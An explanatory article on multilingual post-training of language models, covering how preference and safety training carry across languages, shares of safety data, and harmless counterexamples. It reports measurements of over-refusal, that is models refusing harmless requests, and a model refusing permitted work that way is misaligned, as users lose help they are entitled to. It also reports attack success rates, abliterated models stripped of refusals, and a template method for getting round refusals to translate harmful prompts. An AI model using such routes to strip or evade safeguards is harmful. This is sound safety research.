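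Preference training also helped in languages missing from the preference data. After English-only training, RLOO won 46.3% and lost 39.3% of comparisons in the other 22 languages, while DPO won 42.9% and lost 40.9%. After training on five languages, RLOO won 54.9% and lost 35.5% in the remaining 18, and DPO won 43.3% and lost 39.5%. The averages imply that RLOO won about 52.6% and lost 36.9% in the five training languages, so it did no better in those than in the other 18. But Aya had already learned all 23 languages in pretraining and SFT, so the result is good evidence that preferences carry over between languages a model already handles, but little evidence about languages it barely knows.

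RLOO had a higher average net score than DPO with every data mix. When both trained only on English, however, DPO did better on English prompts, where the RLOO model won 37.5% of direct comparisons and lost 46.5%. RLOO's overall advantage can't be attributed to its formula alone, because it also learned from newly generated answers, and the two methods used different learning rates and drift penalties, which the team chose after trying several values of each.

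### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is a loss of other abilities that comes with alignment. Dang and colleagues found very little of it in the two models trained on 230,000 prompts. Average accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU was 48.2% before training, 48.5% after DPO and 48.0% after RLOO. On MGSM it was 36.6% before, 36.1% after DPO and 35.1% after RLOO. Average accuracy on three tests of common sense and language understanding was 67.6% before training and rose slightly with both methods.

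Individual languages varied more. RLOO lowered the Spanish MGSM score from 45.2% to 38.4%, and DPO lowered the Japanese score from 12.8% to 8.4%. MGSM has 250 problems per language, so the Spanish drop amounts to 17 problems. That is within the margin of error for two separate tests of that size, nearly 9 points, but a question-by-question comparison might show that the drop was real. On open-ended prompts, the DPO model lost to the original Aya in Spanish, with 39.5% wins and 50.0% losses, but beat it in the other 22 languages. The RLOO model beat Aya in all 23.

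The team didn't report these benchmarks for the English-only mix, so we can't tell whether balancing the languages prevented a drop in scores or whether there would have been no drop anyway. Gentle training may also have helped preserve the scores, since DPO used a learning rate of 5e-7 and both methods penalised drift from the starting model. The tests didn't cover safety, which depends on the share of safety data as well as the balance of languages.

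### How few examples are enough

Some earlier work suggested that a model needs very little multilingual data to follow instructions in many languages. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies, by Shaham and colleagues and by Kew and colleagues, in which replacing a small part of the English data with a few other languages improved multilingual performance. Larger replacements brought smaller benefits and sometimes made English worse. Those experiments removed English data as they added other languages, so either change could have harmed English.

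*A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues, 2025) points out other gaps in the earlier studies, which used small models and small datasets and tested only general instruction-following. Its experiments kept 10,000 English examples fixed and added up to 5,000 in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese.

With the smaller of two Aya 23 base models, instruction-following and summarisation stopped improving relative to English after about 400 examples per language, when the four non-English languages made up only 14% of the mix. Maths needed about 13 times as many examples, which raised the non-English share to around two-thirds. That was the largest amount tested, so maths might have kept improving with more. The 35-billion-parameter model needed only 200 to 400 examples per language for any of the tasks, and it did nearly as well with English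 data alone.

The finding that a few examples suffice holds for simple tasks and larger models, but it doesn't necessarily extend to low-resource languages. The four training languages all have plenty of text, as do Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, the languages used to test transfer. Adding data barely changed the gap between trained and untrained languages in the smaller model. The experiments also began with models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so they measured how fast a model learns in a new language, not how well it keeps what it already knows. A few hundred Thai examples may therefore be enough to teach a model to answer in Thai but too few to protect its knowledge of Thai.

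Mixing tasks can also change how much data a model needs. When the smaller Aya model was trained on all three tasks together, its maths performance became erratic and its best average accuracy fell by 8%. The larger model matched its earlier best of 68% with 11,000 maths examples instead of 18,000.

### Adding languages without removing English

Dhaliwal and colleagues gave every language the same number of translated examples, so adding languages did not come at the expense of English. They ran SFT 220 times, on five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using between one and ten languages. The tasks were school maths and calling software tools in the right format. Adding one language to English improved the median English score by 3.4 points in maths and 0.88 in tool calls. In the added language, the gains were 8.4 and 9.27 points.

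Only the smallest model showed clear interference. Its scores on tool calls fell slightly once the mix had more than four or five languages. Larger models held steady in high-resource languages and often improved in low-resource ones. Because the data are parallel translations, a ten-language mix has the same content as an English one but ten times as many examples, so some of the benefit may come from longer training.

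Training on many other languages can't always replace training on the language that users need. Dhaliwal and colleagues compared models trained on nine other languages with models trained on English and the test language. In high-resource languages, the nine-language models always did as well or better. In low-resource languages, they never did better, and they did as well in only 62.5% of cases. Developers who want a model to work well in a low-resource language such as Swahili should therefore include some training data in that language.

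Other SFT results are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues tuned EuroLLM-9B on translated answers in one language at a time, then in seven together. Training on a single language lowered the score in that language by an average of 3.1 points, while joint training lowered scores across the seven by an average of 6.3. The joint run used seven times as many examples at the same high learning rate, so the extra damage could come from more training rather than from conflict between languages. Joint SFT also lowered scores by 5.2 to 8.2 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the training data. Joint DPO slightly raised the average score in all three.

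The order of the data may matter as well as each language's share. In *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models*, Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues (2024) trained models first on English instructions and then on equal amounts of data in 11 other languages. When the two datasets had similar instructions, Mistral-7B's average score on five English tests rose from 0.343 to 0.371 in the second phase. When they started instead from Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, whose training data were different, the average fell from 0.449 to 0.332. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, it fell from 0.372 to 0.178.

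Training in two phases produced higher multilingual averages than one mixed run, at 0.338 to 0.278 for Mistral and 0.427 to 0.289 for Llama. The team argues that two phases also work better in English, but its scores don't support this. Mistral averaged 0.371 in English either way, and Llama averaged 0.265 after two phases but 0.335 after the mixed run. Developers who start from someone else's aligned model often can't get the original data, and they should expect English to suffer if their new mix leaves English out.

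### Language shares in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a program checks the model's answers, so the developer needs problems in each language but not written solutions. A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model tries each problem several times and learns to favour the attempts that score above the group's average. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) used this method to train nine models on computer-generated puzzles. They trained each model separately in each of 11 languages, and once on an equal mix of all 11. Every run had 32,000 prompts, so the mix had only about 2,900 per language. The results below are from runs that rewarded the model for reasoning in English.

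Much of the improvement carried over between languages, but low-resource languages benefited most from their own data. On new examples of the training puzzles, English scores rose by an average of 25.9 points after English-only training and 23.8 after mixed training. Swahili scores rose by 32.2 points after Swahili-only training but only 20.7 after mixed training. Training on Telugu alone raised Swahili scores by 20.5 points, so including Swahili as one-eleventh of the mixed prompts added almost nothing. When the total number of prompts is fixed, an equal share for each language may be too small.

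The same training severely reduced performance on other tasks. On hard maths, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by an average of 15.7 points in the training language and 20.7 points in other languages, even though its scores on easy maths rose slightly. The version of the model that had only been pretrained gained about 14 points on hard maths, but its accuracy started at just 3%, so it could not have fallen much.

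English prompts reduced these losses. Training only on English caused small average drops in hard maths, while the equal mix, which was 9% English, could still cause large ones. After training only on Swahili or Telugu, the Qwen3 models also got much worse in other languages at puzzles containing English text, but not in the language they had trained on. Training on the equal mix did not have this effect.

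Dobler and colleagues ran each experiment once, with the same settings for every model, so better tuning might prevent some of the losses. They also left out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Dang and colleagues had used. Adding it could protect existing skills but reduce the gains. The results still suggest that English should have more than an equal share when the starting model is already strong at reasoning, though Dobler and colleagues didn't test any English share between 9% and 100%.

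## Setting the share of safety data in a multilingual mix

A developer has to decide how to divide the training data among languages and how much of it should teach safe behaviour. With too little safety data, the model may go on answering harmful requests in some languages, while too much may make it refuse harmless requests and leaves less data for training its ordinary skills.

One overall percentage can hide very uneven training. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the safety share was 25% overall, but two-thirds in English and zero in the other five languages. It is better to calculate the share for each language $l$:

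$$s_l = \frac{h_l + b_l}{h_l + b_l + g_l}$$

Here $h_l$ is the number of harmful requests paired with refusals, $b_l$ is the number of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and are paired with ordinary answers, and $g_l$ is the number of general instructions.

The right share depends on how safe the starting model already is in each language and on what the general data contain, so the developer has to try several. The developer can keep the general data fixed and add safety data in steps, for example until $s_l$ reaches 5%, 10% and 20%, measuring attack success, over-refusal and skill in every language after each run. The best choice is usually the smallest share beyond which more safety data no longer lowers attack success in the weakest language by more than the margin of error. Adding data also lengthens training, so each run needs a control with the same number of extra ordinary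 examples, as Yoon and colleagues used.

### Harmless counterexamples

A harmless counterexample is a request that resembles a harmful one but deserves an ordinary answer, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Without such examples, a single word may be enough to predict a refusal. Suppose a feature $f$, such as the word "kill", occurs in $h_f$ training requests with refusals and $b_f$ with ordinary answers. If the model relied on that feature alone, the refusal rate that minimises the SFT loss would be

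$$P(\text{refuse} \mid f) = \frac{h_f}{h_f + b_f}$$

If the training data contains 900 refusals and 100 answers to prompts with the word "kill", the refusal rate for that word is 90%. Adding 800 harmless prompts that contain the word, each with an answer, lowers the rate to 50%, and the model can then reduce its loss further only by using the rest of the sentence. English counterexamples may not help much with the Thai word for "kill", so each language should have its own.

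The misleading feature can also be the form of a request. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, added about 25,000 short harmless tasks to their training mix because nearly all the short task requests in their safety data were paired with refusals. A model could have learned to refuse any short request that began with "Write" or "Explain".

### Three safety shares in six languages

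In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of different shares of safety data in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. They started from an older checkpoint of Aya 23 8B, the model that Dang and colleagues used.

Native speakers wrote about 900 harmful prompts in each language. The team took 100 of these per language as seeds and had Command R+ rephrase them, which produced 5,457 training prompts. Command R+ and a larger Aya model answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. For the general data, the team translated 10,000 English prompts into the other five languages, for a total of 60,000. They then compared three mixes:

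- 0% safety: all 60,000 general examples
- 15% safety: the 5,457 safety examples and 30,000 general ones
- 100% safety: the 5,457 safety examples alone

They ran SFT on the preferred answers, then trained an SFT model further with DPO. To test safety, they translated the harmful English prompts into the other languages and had GPT-4 label the replies. They also had GPT-4 compare each model with the starting checkpoint on Dolly-200, a set of 200 ordinary prompts, in each language.

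Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) report the results for all three mixes in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* and use them as a baseline for merged models.

| Safety share | Training examples | SFT: fall in harmful replies | SFT: win rate | DPO: fall in harmful replies | DPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60,000 | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% | 35,457 | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
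| 100% | 5,457 | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |

The starting model gave harmful replies to 31.3% of the prompts. After SFT, the rate was therefore about 18.4% with no safety data, 13.6% with the 15% mix and 11.2% with safety data alone. After DPO, the rates were 19.0%, 14.2% and 10.0%.

SFT without any safety data achieved more than half of the largest SFT reduction. The general answers may have taught the model some caution, since they came from capable chat models and GPT-4 had picked the better of each pair. A developer who measures only the finished model could credit the safety data with an improvement that ordinary alignment would have produced without it.

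### Why the win rates moved in opposite directions

As the share of safety data increased, the win rate fell by 5.2 points under SFT and rose by 4.3 points under DPO. There are several problems with concluding from these results that safety data harm general skill under SFT and improve it under DPO.

The 15% and 100% mixes contain the same number of safety examples, but the 100% mix omits the 30,000 general examples. Comparing them therefore shows the effect of removing general data, not of adding safety data. The lower SFT win rate may come from less training on ordinary requests.

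The runs also differed in length. The DPO runs used batches of 128 pairs and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 150 steps. One pass through the safety-only data takes about 43 steps, so the safety-only run ended before reaching the full learning rate unless it made at least four passes. It may have changed the model less than the other runs did.

Differences between the general and safety text could also have affected DPO. In the general data, GPT-4 preferred a machine translation to Command R+'s own answer in 57% of the Hindi pairs and 20% to 36% of the pairs in the other four translated languages. The safety data had no translated answers, so the safety-only mix may have taught the model to write more naturally. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the SFT model's win rate fell even though it was trained on the same preferred answers.

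Chance may also have contributed. With 200 prompts in each of six languages, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 2.6 to 3.7 points. Mixes with neighbouring shares of safety data could easily have the same true win rate, and even the differences between the 0% and 100% mixes are near the limit of what the test can detect.

The baseline was also easy to beat. Aakanksha and colleagues note that nobody had optimised the starting checkpoint for safety, and even a model trained only on refusals and other safe answers beat it on ordinary prompts, probably because those answers taught it to write more fully or clearly. A developer who starts from a well-tuned chat model has less room to improve it and a greater risk of making it worse. GPT-4 both chose the training answers and judged the results, so a bias in its preferences would raise all the win rates. Dolly-200 consists of ordinary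 requests, so a model could score well on it while refusing harmless questions that sound risky.

Some test prompts may have overlapped with the training data. Aakanksha and colleagues took their seeds from the same dataset as the test, which they describe as the unaltered dataset in one place and as held out in another. The 100 English seeds would be about 10% of the English prompts. If the starting model answered these as badly as the rest, making all of them safe would lower the overall rate of unsafe answers by about 3 points. The gap between the 0% and 100% mixes is 7 points with SFT and 9 with DPO, so direct overlap can't explain the whole gap. Similarities in style and subject between training and test prompts could still have made the safety data look more effective than it would be against unfamiliar attacks.

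The results show that a mix with 15% safety data can make a poorly protected model both safer and more helpful, but they don't identify the best share.

### Losses in translation

The 15% mix looked less favourable on translation. Aakanksha and colleagues tested the models on FLORES-200, which scores translations by their overlap with reference translations. The DPO model with the 71.0% win rate fell from 32.3 to 25.7 when translating out of English and from 37.8 to 29.5 when translating into it. The SFT model lost 2.8 and 5.3 points, respectively.

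The team attributes the losses to a lack of translation examples in the training data. This is plausible, but they report translation scores only for the 15% mix, so it is unclear how much of the loss the safety data caused. Running DPO directly on the starting checkpoint, without SFT first, lowered the scores by only 0.8 and 4.1 points. It also brought less improvement, with 22.4% of replies harmful, a win rate of 48.0% and a loss rate of 39.2%.

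### Global and local harms

Aakanksha and colleagues distinguish global harms, which are recognisable anywhere, from local harms, which are recognisable only with knowledge of a place. For example, an insult aimed at a small ethnic group may look harmless to someone who has never heard of the group. Annotators labelled 34% of the prompts across the original eight languages as local.

The team varied which of these harms the safety data covered, while keeping the safety share at 15%. After DPO with only local examples, the model gave harmful replies to 7.6% of local prompts and 8.0% of global ones. With only global examples, the rates were 10.7% and 12.2%, and with both they were 10.6% and 12.9%. Under SFT, the choice made little difference. Local examples may teach a broader idea of harm, but the team ran each combination only once, and adding global examples oddly made the model worse at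 handling global harms.

Averages also hide differences between languages and tests. DPO with the 15% mix lowered harmful replies in Hindi by 72.4% on prompts written by native speakers, but by only about 43% on prompts translated from English. In French, it reduced harmful replies overall but increased them for local harms.

GPT-4, the judge, may have missed many harmful replies. Native speakers rated 30.5% of the DPO model's replies as harmful, while GPT-4 rated only 14.4% as harmful. For the starting model, the figures were 56.7% and 30.8%. Both sets of ratings show a large improvement, but the native speakers' rate for the aligned model is about the same as GPT-4's rate for the starting model.

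### Templates for harmful and harmless requests

Writing local prompts and matching counterexamples by hand in dozens of languages would be slow, and chat models often refuse to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger and colleagues get around this by removing the harmful part first. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, contains well over a million prompts, built in three steps:

1. A model replaces the few words that make a request harmful with a labelled blank. A template might read "How do I make SUBSTANCE at home?"
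2. The model translates the template, which no longer contains anything dangerous, and another model checks the result.
3. The first model fills the blank in the target language with a harmful term, a harmless one such as soap, or a harmful one specific to the local culture.

The harmful and harmless versions have the same wording around the blank, so the shared wording alone isn't enough to decide whether to refuse. A full answer to some harmless versions would include dangerous detail, so the team trains the model to answer these partially and leaves them out of the over-refusal test.

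The training prompts come from 2,000 English seeds and cover 44 languages. For testing, the team held out another 500 seeds from the same source and used 200 from HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, in 60 languages. No variant of a test seed appears in the training data, which avoids the direct overlap that was possible in the 2024 study.

In the SFT mix, refusals account for 10.5% of the training signal, harmless counterexamples for 16.0% and general instructions for 73.5%. The safety share is 10.5% if it counts only refusals and 26.5% if it also counts the counterexamples. Developers comparing published mixes need to check which definition each one uses.

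After SFT, the team had each model answer the safety prompts several times and built DPO pairs from its own replies. They paired a refusal with an unsafe answer for harmful prompts, and a helpful answer with a refusal for harmless ones. The fine-tuned Apertus-8B-Instruct, a multilingual Swiss model, almost never complied with harmful requests, so 91% of its 58,272 pairs came from harmless ones.

### Results after SFT and DPO

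The table shows attack success and over-refusal on the HarmBench prompts, averaged over 60 languages. It also shows over-refusal in English. MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school maths problems) measure skill.

| Model and stage | Attack success | Over-refusal, all languages | Over-refusal, English | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B-Instruct, before | 10.3 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
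| after SFT | 3.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| after SFT and DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, before | 21.5 | 2.7 | 10.3 | 67.1 | 83.0 |
| after SFT | 4.3 | 28.4 | 10.3 | 60.6 | 75.6 |
| after SFT and DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 10.1 | 62.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 15.9 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| after SFT | 1.7 | 14.1 | 6.4 | 65.2 | 67.9 |
| after SFT and DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 63.6 | 68.5 |

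SFT greatly reduced attack success in all three models but raised average over-refusal. DPO then lowered over-refusal without undoing the protection, probably because most of its pairs rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests. Apertus ended with lower attack success and less over-refusal than it started with, but Olmo still refused about seven times as many harmless requests as it did at the start.

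An English-only test would have missed the problem in Olmo, since its English over-refusal stayed near 10% throughout. Before training, the model had an attack success rate of 1.3% in English and 21.5% across all languages. Its average over-refusal may have been low at that point because it refused too little outside English, rather than because it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones well.

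The protection also extended to languages that were not in the safety data. After SFT and DPO, attack success in 16 such languages fell from 11.0% to 2.3% for Apertus, from 15.1% to 3.3% for Olmo and from 16.0% to 2.1% for Llama. However, Olmo's rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, which was among the training languages. Perhaps the original model was too weak in Amharic to give usable answers to harmful requests and training made it more fluent, but this can't be confirmed from the published scores.

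All three models lost skill, especially in maths. Apertus lost 11.9 points on GSM8K and Llama lost 15.5. The team also tested instruction-following with IFEval and a range of reasoning tasks with BBH. All the reported skill scores come from English versions of these tests. The results therefore show that the models became safer in many languages and lost some skill in English, but they don't show whether the models kept their skill in other languages.

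### Whether the safety data caused the losses

The general instructions may have caused some of the lost skill. Neuwinger and colleagues also trained two pretrained Apertus models on the safety data alone, including the counterexamples. The last column gives the share of 750 harmless English cybersecurity requests that each model refused.

| Starting model and SFT data | Attack success | Over-refusal, non-English | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K | Cybersecurity refusals |
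|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, full mix | 3.3 | 13.5 | 67.8 | 59.1 | 45.2 | 4.6 |
| Apertus-8B, safety data only | 3.0 | 12.5 | 46.8 | 52.6 | 44.7 | 38.7 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, full mix | 3.6 | 15.6 | 73.2 | 57.7 | 58.0 | 5.2 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, safety data only | 4.1 | 10.9 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 66.8 | 66.6 |

Removing the general data barely changed attack success, so these models did not need a higher safety share to be safe. Without that data, the older Apertus became much worse at following instructions and lost 6.5 points on MMLU, while the newer one improved on MMLU and GSM8K. The newer model's gains suggest that the general instructions had damaged its maths, and the team also suspects that their quality was to blame.

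Without general data, the models refused many harmless technical requests about cybersecurity, even though their over-refusal on MSafeTemp was no higher. The counterexamples seem to have taught the models to answer requests like those in the templates, but not every harmless request that sounds risky. DPO reduced the cybersecurity refusals to 2.4% and 4.1%, so later training can correct some of this over-refusal.

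Llama shows a similar gap between tests. After SFT and DPO, its over-refusal rate on MSafeTemp ended close to where it started, but its rate on OR-Bench, an English test, rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Apertus's rate on OR-Bench fell from 82.6% to 34.6%. The team's judge labeled about 20% of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless prompts as harmful, so a good model should refuse some of them.

### How reliable the harmless labels are

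The same problem is worse in MSafeTemp. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers made 600 judgements in 11 languages. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They often rejected a "harmless" label because a softened or fictional request still seemed dangerous.

A model that refused every contested request and answered the rest would have an over-refusal rate of about 35% on such a set, and the experts might consider its behaviour correct. Olmo's 28.4% therefore can't all be counted as error. Doubtful labels can also do harm in training by teaching a model to answer requests that some speakers would want it to refuse. A developer should have native speakers check the counterexamples in each language. Where the speakers disagree, the developer should remove the counterexample or write a partial answer for it.

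The severity of refusals also matters. When the team counted only full refusals, most of the over-refusal after SFT disappeared, so many of those replies were hedged or incomplete. A measure such as Safety Cost would detect these partial refusals.

The contribution of the local examples is less clear. With the wording held fixed, local and generic terms produced unsafe answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours they elicited were the same. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that local terms expose failures that translation misses. But the rate of unsafe answers also varied greatly among generic terms, so changing the term might expose new failures whether or not the replacement is local. All the training mixes they compare include local examples, so the effect of those examples on the finished model remains unknown.

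### English-only and multilingual refusals

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested whether refusals learned in English carry over to other languages, as a developer with little multilingual safety data might hope. They used RefusEU, a dataset covering 12 European languages, in which each training pair has a refusal as the chosen answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. They ran DPO on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters whose refusal behaviour others had removed by abliteration.

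Attack success in the table is an average over the 12 languages. The Global MMLU scores are averages over nine of those languages plus Chinese and Korean.

| Training data | Pairs | Attack success, 8B | Attack success, 70B | Global MMLU, 8B | Global MMLU, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.38 | 67.93 | 52.35 | 72.97 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52 | 5.12 | 52.36 | 72.88 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20 | 2.89 | 52.31 | 72.74 |
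| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.52 | 0.47 | 52.04 | 72.73 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13 | 2.01 | 52.24 | 72.86 |

In Krasnodębska and colleagues' results, the balanced set of 12 languages gave the lowest attack success only for the larger model, although they write that it did so for both. The larger model benefited substantially in some languages. After English-only training, attacks on it succeeded 19.8% of the time in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on the balanced set. The smaller model was slightly safer on average after English-only training.

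The balanced set had 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so the larger model may have benefited from more training as well as more languages. A fairer comparison comes from separate runs that each trained the smaller model on 2,889 pairs in a single language. Average attack success was 2.5% after training on English and 20.8% after training on Latvian. Even on Latvian prompts, attack success was slightly lower after training on English (6.2%) than after training on Latvian (8.1%). However, both Llama models had received safety training before abliteration, and the English refusals may have restored some of its effect. A model straight from pretraining might need more safety data in each language.

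English-only training also made the 8B model less likely to reply in the user's language, with the proportion of such replies falling by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Slovak speaker who asks for something harmful may therefore get a refusal in English, which counts as safe but is a loss of multilingual skill. Training on the balanced set also reduced the 8B model's language consistency, while the 70B model almost always answered in the right language after every training run.

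Knowledge barely changed, even though these runs used only safety data. The largest average drop on Global MMLU was 0.31 points, for the smaller model trained on the balanced set. This is better evidence about multilingual retention than MSafeTemp provides, since the test covers 11 languages. But in a small writing test with 50 prompts per language, the smaller model's fluency and correctness fell more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

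RefusEU has no harmless counterexamples, and the team did not test over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checkpoint trained on RefusEU and found an average attack success rate of 0.0% on MultiJail in languages other than English, compared with 0.9% for their own SFT and DPO version. The 0.0% could mean excellent protection or a model that refuses too readily. Developers who use RefusEU should add harmless requests with ordinary answers in the same languages, and test on different harmless requests before release.

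## Using English answers to train answers in other languages

Most models behave best in English, so a developer who lacks good training answers in another language can use the model's own English behaviour as a guide. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that refusals trained only in English carried over to other European languages without such guidance, but a developer has little control over this transfer. Four published methods make English an explicit target. They train the model to write an English answer first, to prefer translations of its English answers, to match the strength of its English preference for safe answers, or to imitate what it would have written after seeing the request in English.

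### Writing an English answer first

In *PLUG* (2023), Zhihan Zhang, Dong-Ho Lee and colleagues use English as a pivot inside the reply itself. The model learns to answer a request in English and then in the user's language. Suppose a Thai request $x$ has an English answer $y_{\text{en}}$ and a Thai answer $y_{\text{th}}$. Applying the SFT loss to the two answers in sequence gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{en}} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{th}} \mid x, y_{\text{en}})$$

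The first term teaches the model to understand the Thai request well enough to answer it in English. The second teaches it to write the Thai answer with the English one in its context, which is more like translating than composing. The developer needs Thai requests with matching answers in both languages, and can produce them by translating an English instruction set.

The finished model writes two answers to every request, which roughly doubles its output, and any error in the English answer is likely to reappear in the Thai one. The model is still trained with SFT on written answers, which did more damage than DPO in the knowledge tests described earlier. Models that reason in English before replying work similarly. The other three designs use English only during training, so the finished model can answer directly in the user's language.

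### Ranking translated answers above direct ones

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving*, turn the gap between languages into preference data. If a model answers better in English than in German, its English answer will probably still be better after translation into German. The model can therefore write both halves of each pair, and nobody has to rank them:

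1. The model answers the same request in English and in each of the other languages.
2. It translates its English answer into the other languages, and one randomly chosen non-English answer into English.
3. In German, the translated English answer becomes the chosen one and the direct German answer the rejected one. In English, the direct answer is the chosen one and the translated answer the rejected one.
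4. The model trains on all the pairs, and the updated model repeats the process.

Suppose a model gives two tips in English but only one in German. The resulting pairs would be:

| | German pair | English pair |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nenne zwei Möglichkeiten, zu Hause Wasser zu sparen. | Name two ways to save water at home. |
| Chosen | Duschen Sie kürzer und reparieren Sie tropfende Wasserhähne. | Take shorter showers and fix dripping taps. |
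| Rejected | Duschen Sie kürzer. | Take shorter showers. |

The loss adds an SFT term, averaged over the $|y_c|$ tokens of the chosen answer, to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and DPO's $\beta$ to 0.1. If the chosen German answer has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −30, the SFT term starts at 30/20, or 1.5. The DPO term starts at $\log 2$, or 0.69, because the model is identical to its frozen copy before the first training step. If training then raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 10 and lowers the rejected answer's by 5, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. The DPO term falls to 0.20 and the SFT term to 1.0.

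The SFT term matters because the DPO term depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. If the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected answer's by 20, the DPO term would again be 0.20, even though the chosen answer had become less likely. The SFT term would rise to 1.75, penalizing the drop.

The method depends on the English answer being better. On 100 pairs per language, GPT-4 preferred the translated answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct 79% of the time in Japanese and 70% in German, but only 57% in Spanish. Many of the Spanish pairs may therefore be useless for training, or even reinforce the wrong preference. The Japanese figure is high partly because Llama 3 often answered Japanese requests in the wrong language, so some of what the model learns from these pairs is just to reply in the right one.

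### Results in English and four other languages

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 requests in each of five languages. The table shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on X-AlpacaEval, a multilingual set of 805 open-ended prompts. The SFT row is for the model trained on its own English answers and its translations of them.

| Training | English | Spanish | French | German | Russian |
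|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| SFT on translated answers | 21.9 | 19.0 | 18.2 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Preference pairs, one round | 30.1 | 21.8 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| Preference pairs, two rounds | 34.1 | 21.2 | 20.3 | 16.0 | 19.3 |

English performance fell by 3 points after SFT but rose by 9 after two rounds of preference training. The SFT run used a learning rate 20 times higher and made three passes through the data instead of one, so the loss function may not explain the whole difference. In German, SFT did about as well as training on the preference pairs.

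The preference training did not reduce the model's knowledge. Accuracy on a translated MMLU rose from 65.7% to 65.9% in English and from 56.7% to 56.9% on average across six languages. In a separate run on maths problems, the English MGSM score rose from 70.0% to 72.0%, a gain of only five problems, while the average over the five training languages rose by 11.6 points. Yang and colleagues did not test safety.

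Training on these pairs may also make answers sound translated. In Dang and colleagues' preference data, translated answers were usually the rejected ones, but here the chosen German answer is always a translation. Yang and colleagues argue that language models translate fluently enough to avoid this problem, but GPT-4 judged the results, and a German reader might notice stiffness that GPT-4 missed.

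### Matching the English preference for safe answers

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, transfer the strength of a preference rather than an answer. For a harmful request $x$ with a safe answer $y_s$ and an unsafe one $y_u$, they define the reward gap as

$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_s|}\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_u|}\log \pi_\theta(y_u \mid x)$$

Dividing by length stops long answers from counting as improbable just because they have more tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average gap in English was 1.58, which means the safe answer's tokens were about 4.9 times as probable as the unsafe answer's, on a geometric average. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, so the model barely favoured the safe answer, and 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with 9% in English. The gap and the attack success rate are only loosely related, since Korean and Chinese had similar gaps of 0.29 and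 0.36 but success rates of 50% and 22%.

MPO (Multilingual reward gaP Optimization) trains the gap in each target language towards the English gap for the same request:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = \left(\beta\,\text{RG}_{\text{target}} - \text{RG}_{\text{English}}\right)^2 + \left\lVert h_{\text{English}} - h_{\text{English}}^{\text{ref}} \right\rVert^2$$

A frozen copy of the model supplies the English gap. If the scaled target gap is smaller than the English gap, training makes the safe answer more likely and the unsafe one less likely. If it is larger, training does the reverse. This adjustment stops when the two gaps are equal, whereas DPO has no such stopping point. The second term keeps $h$, the model's internal activity at the last token of the English request, close to its original value.

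The data were 100 English preference pairs and their Google translations into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, 700 in total. The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last three rows replace the English gap with the gap from another language.

| Training | English | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Six-language average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
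| None | 14.6 | 16.8 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 31.9 |
| DPO | 6.4 | 2.5 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 14.7 |
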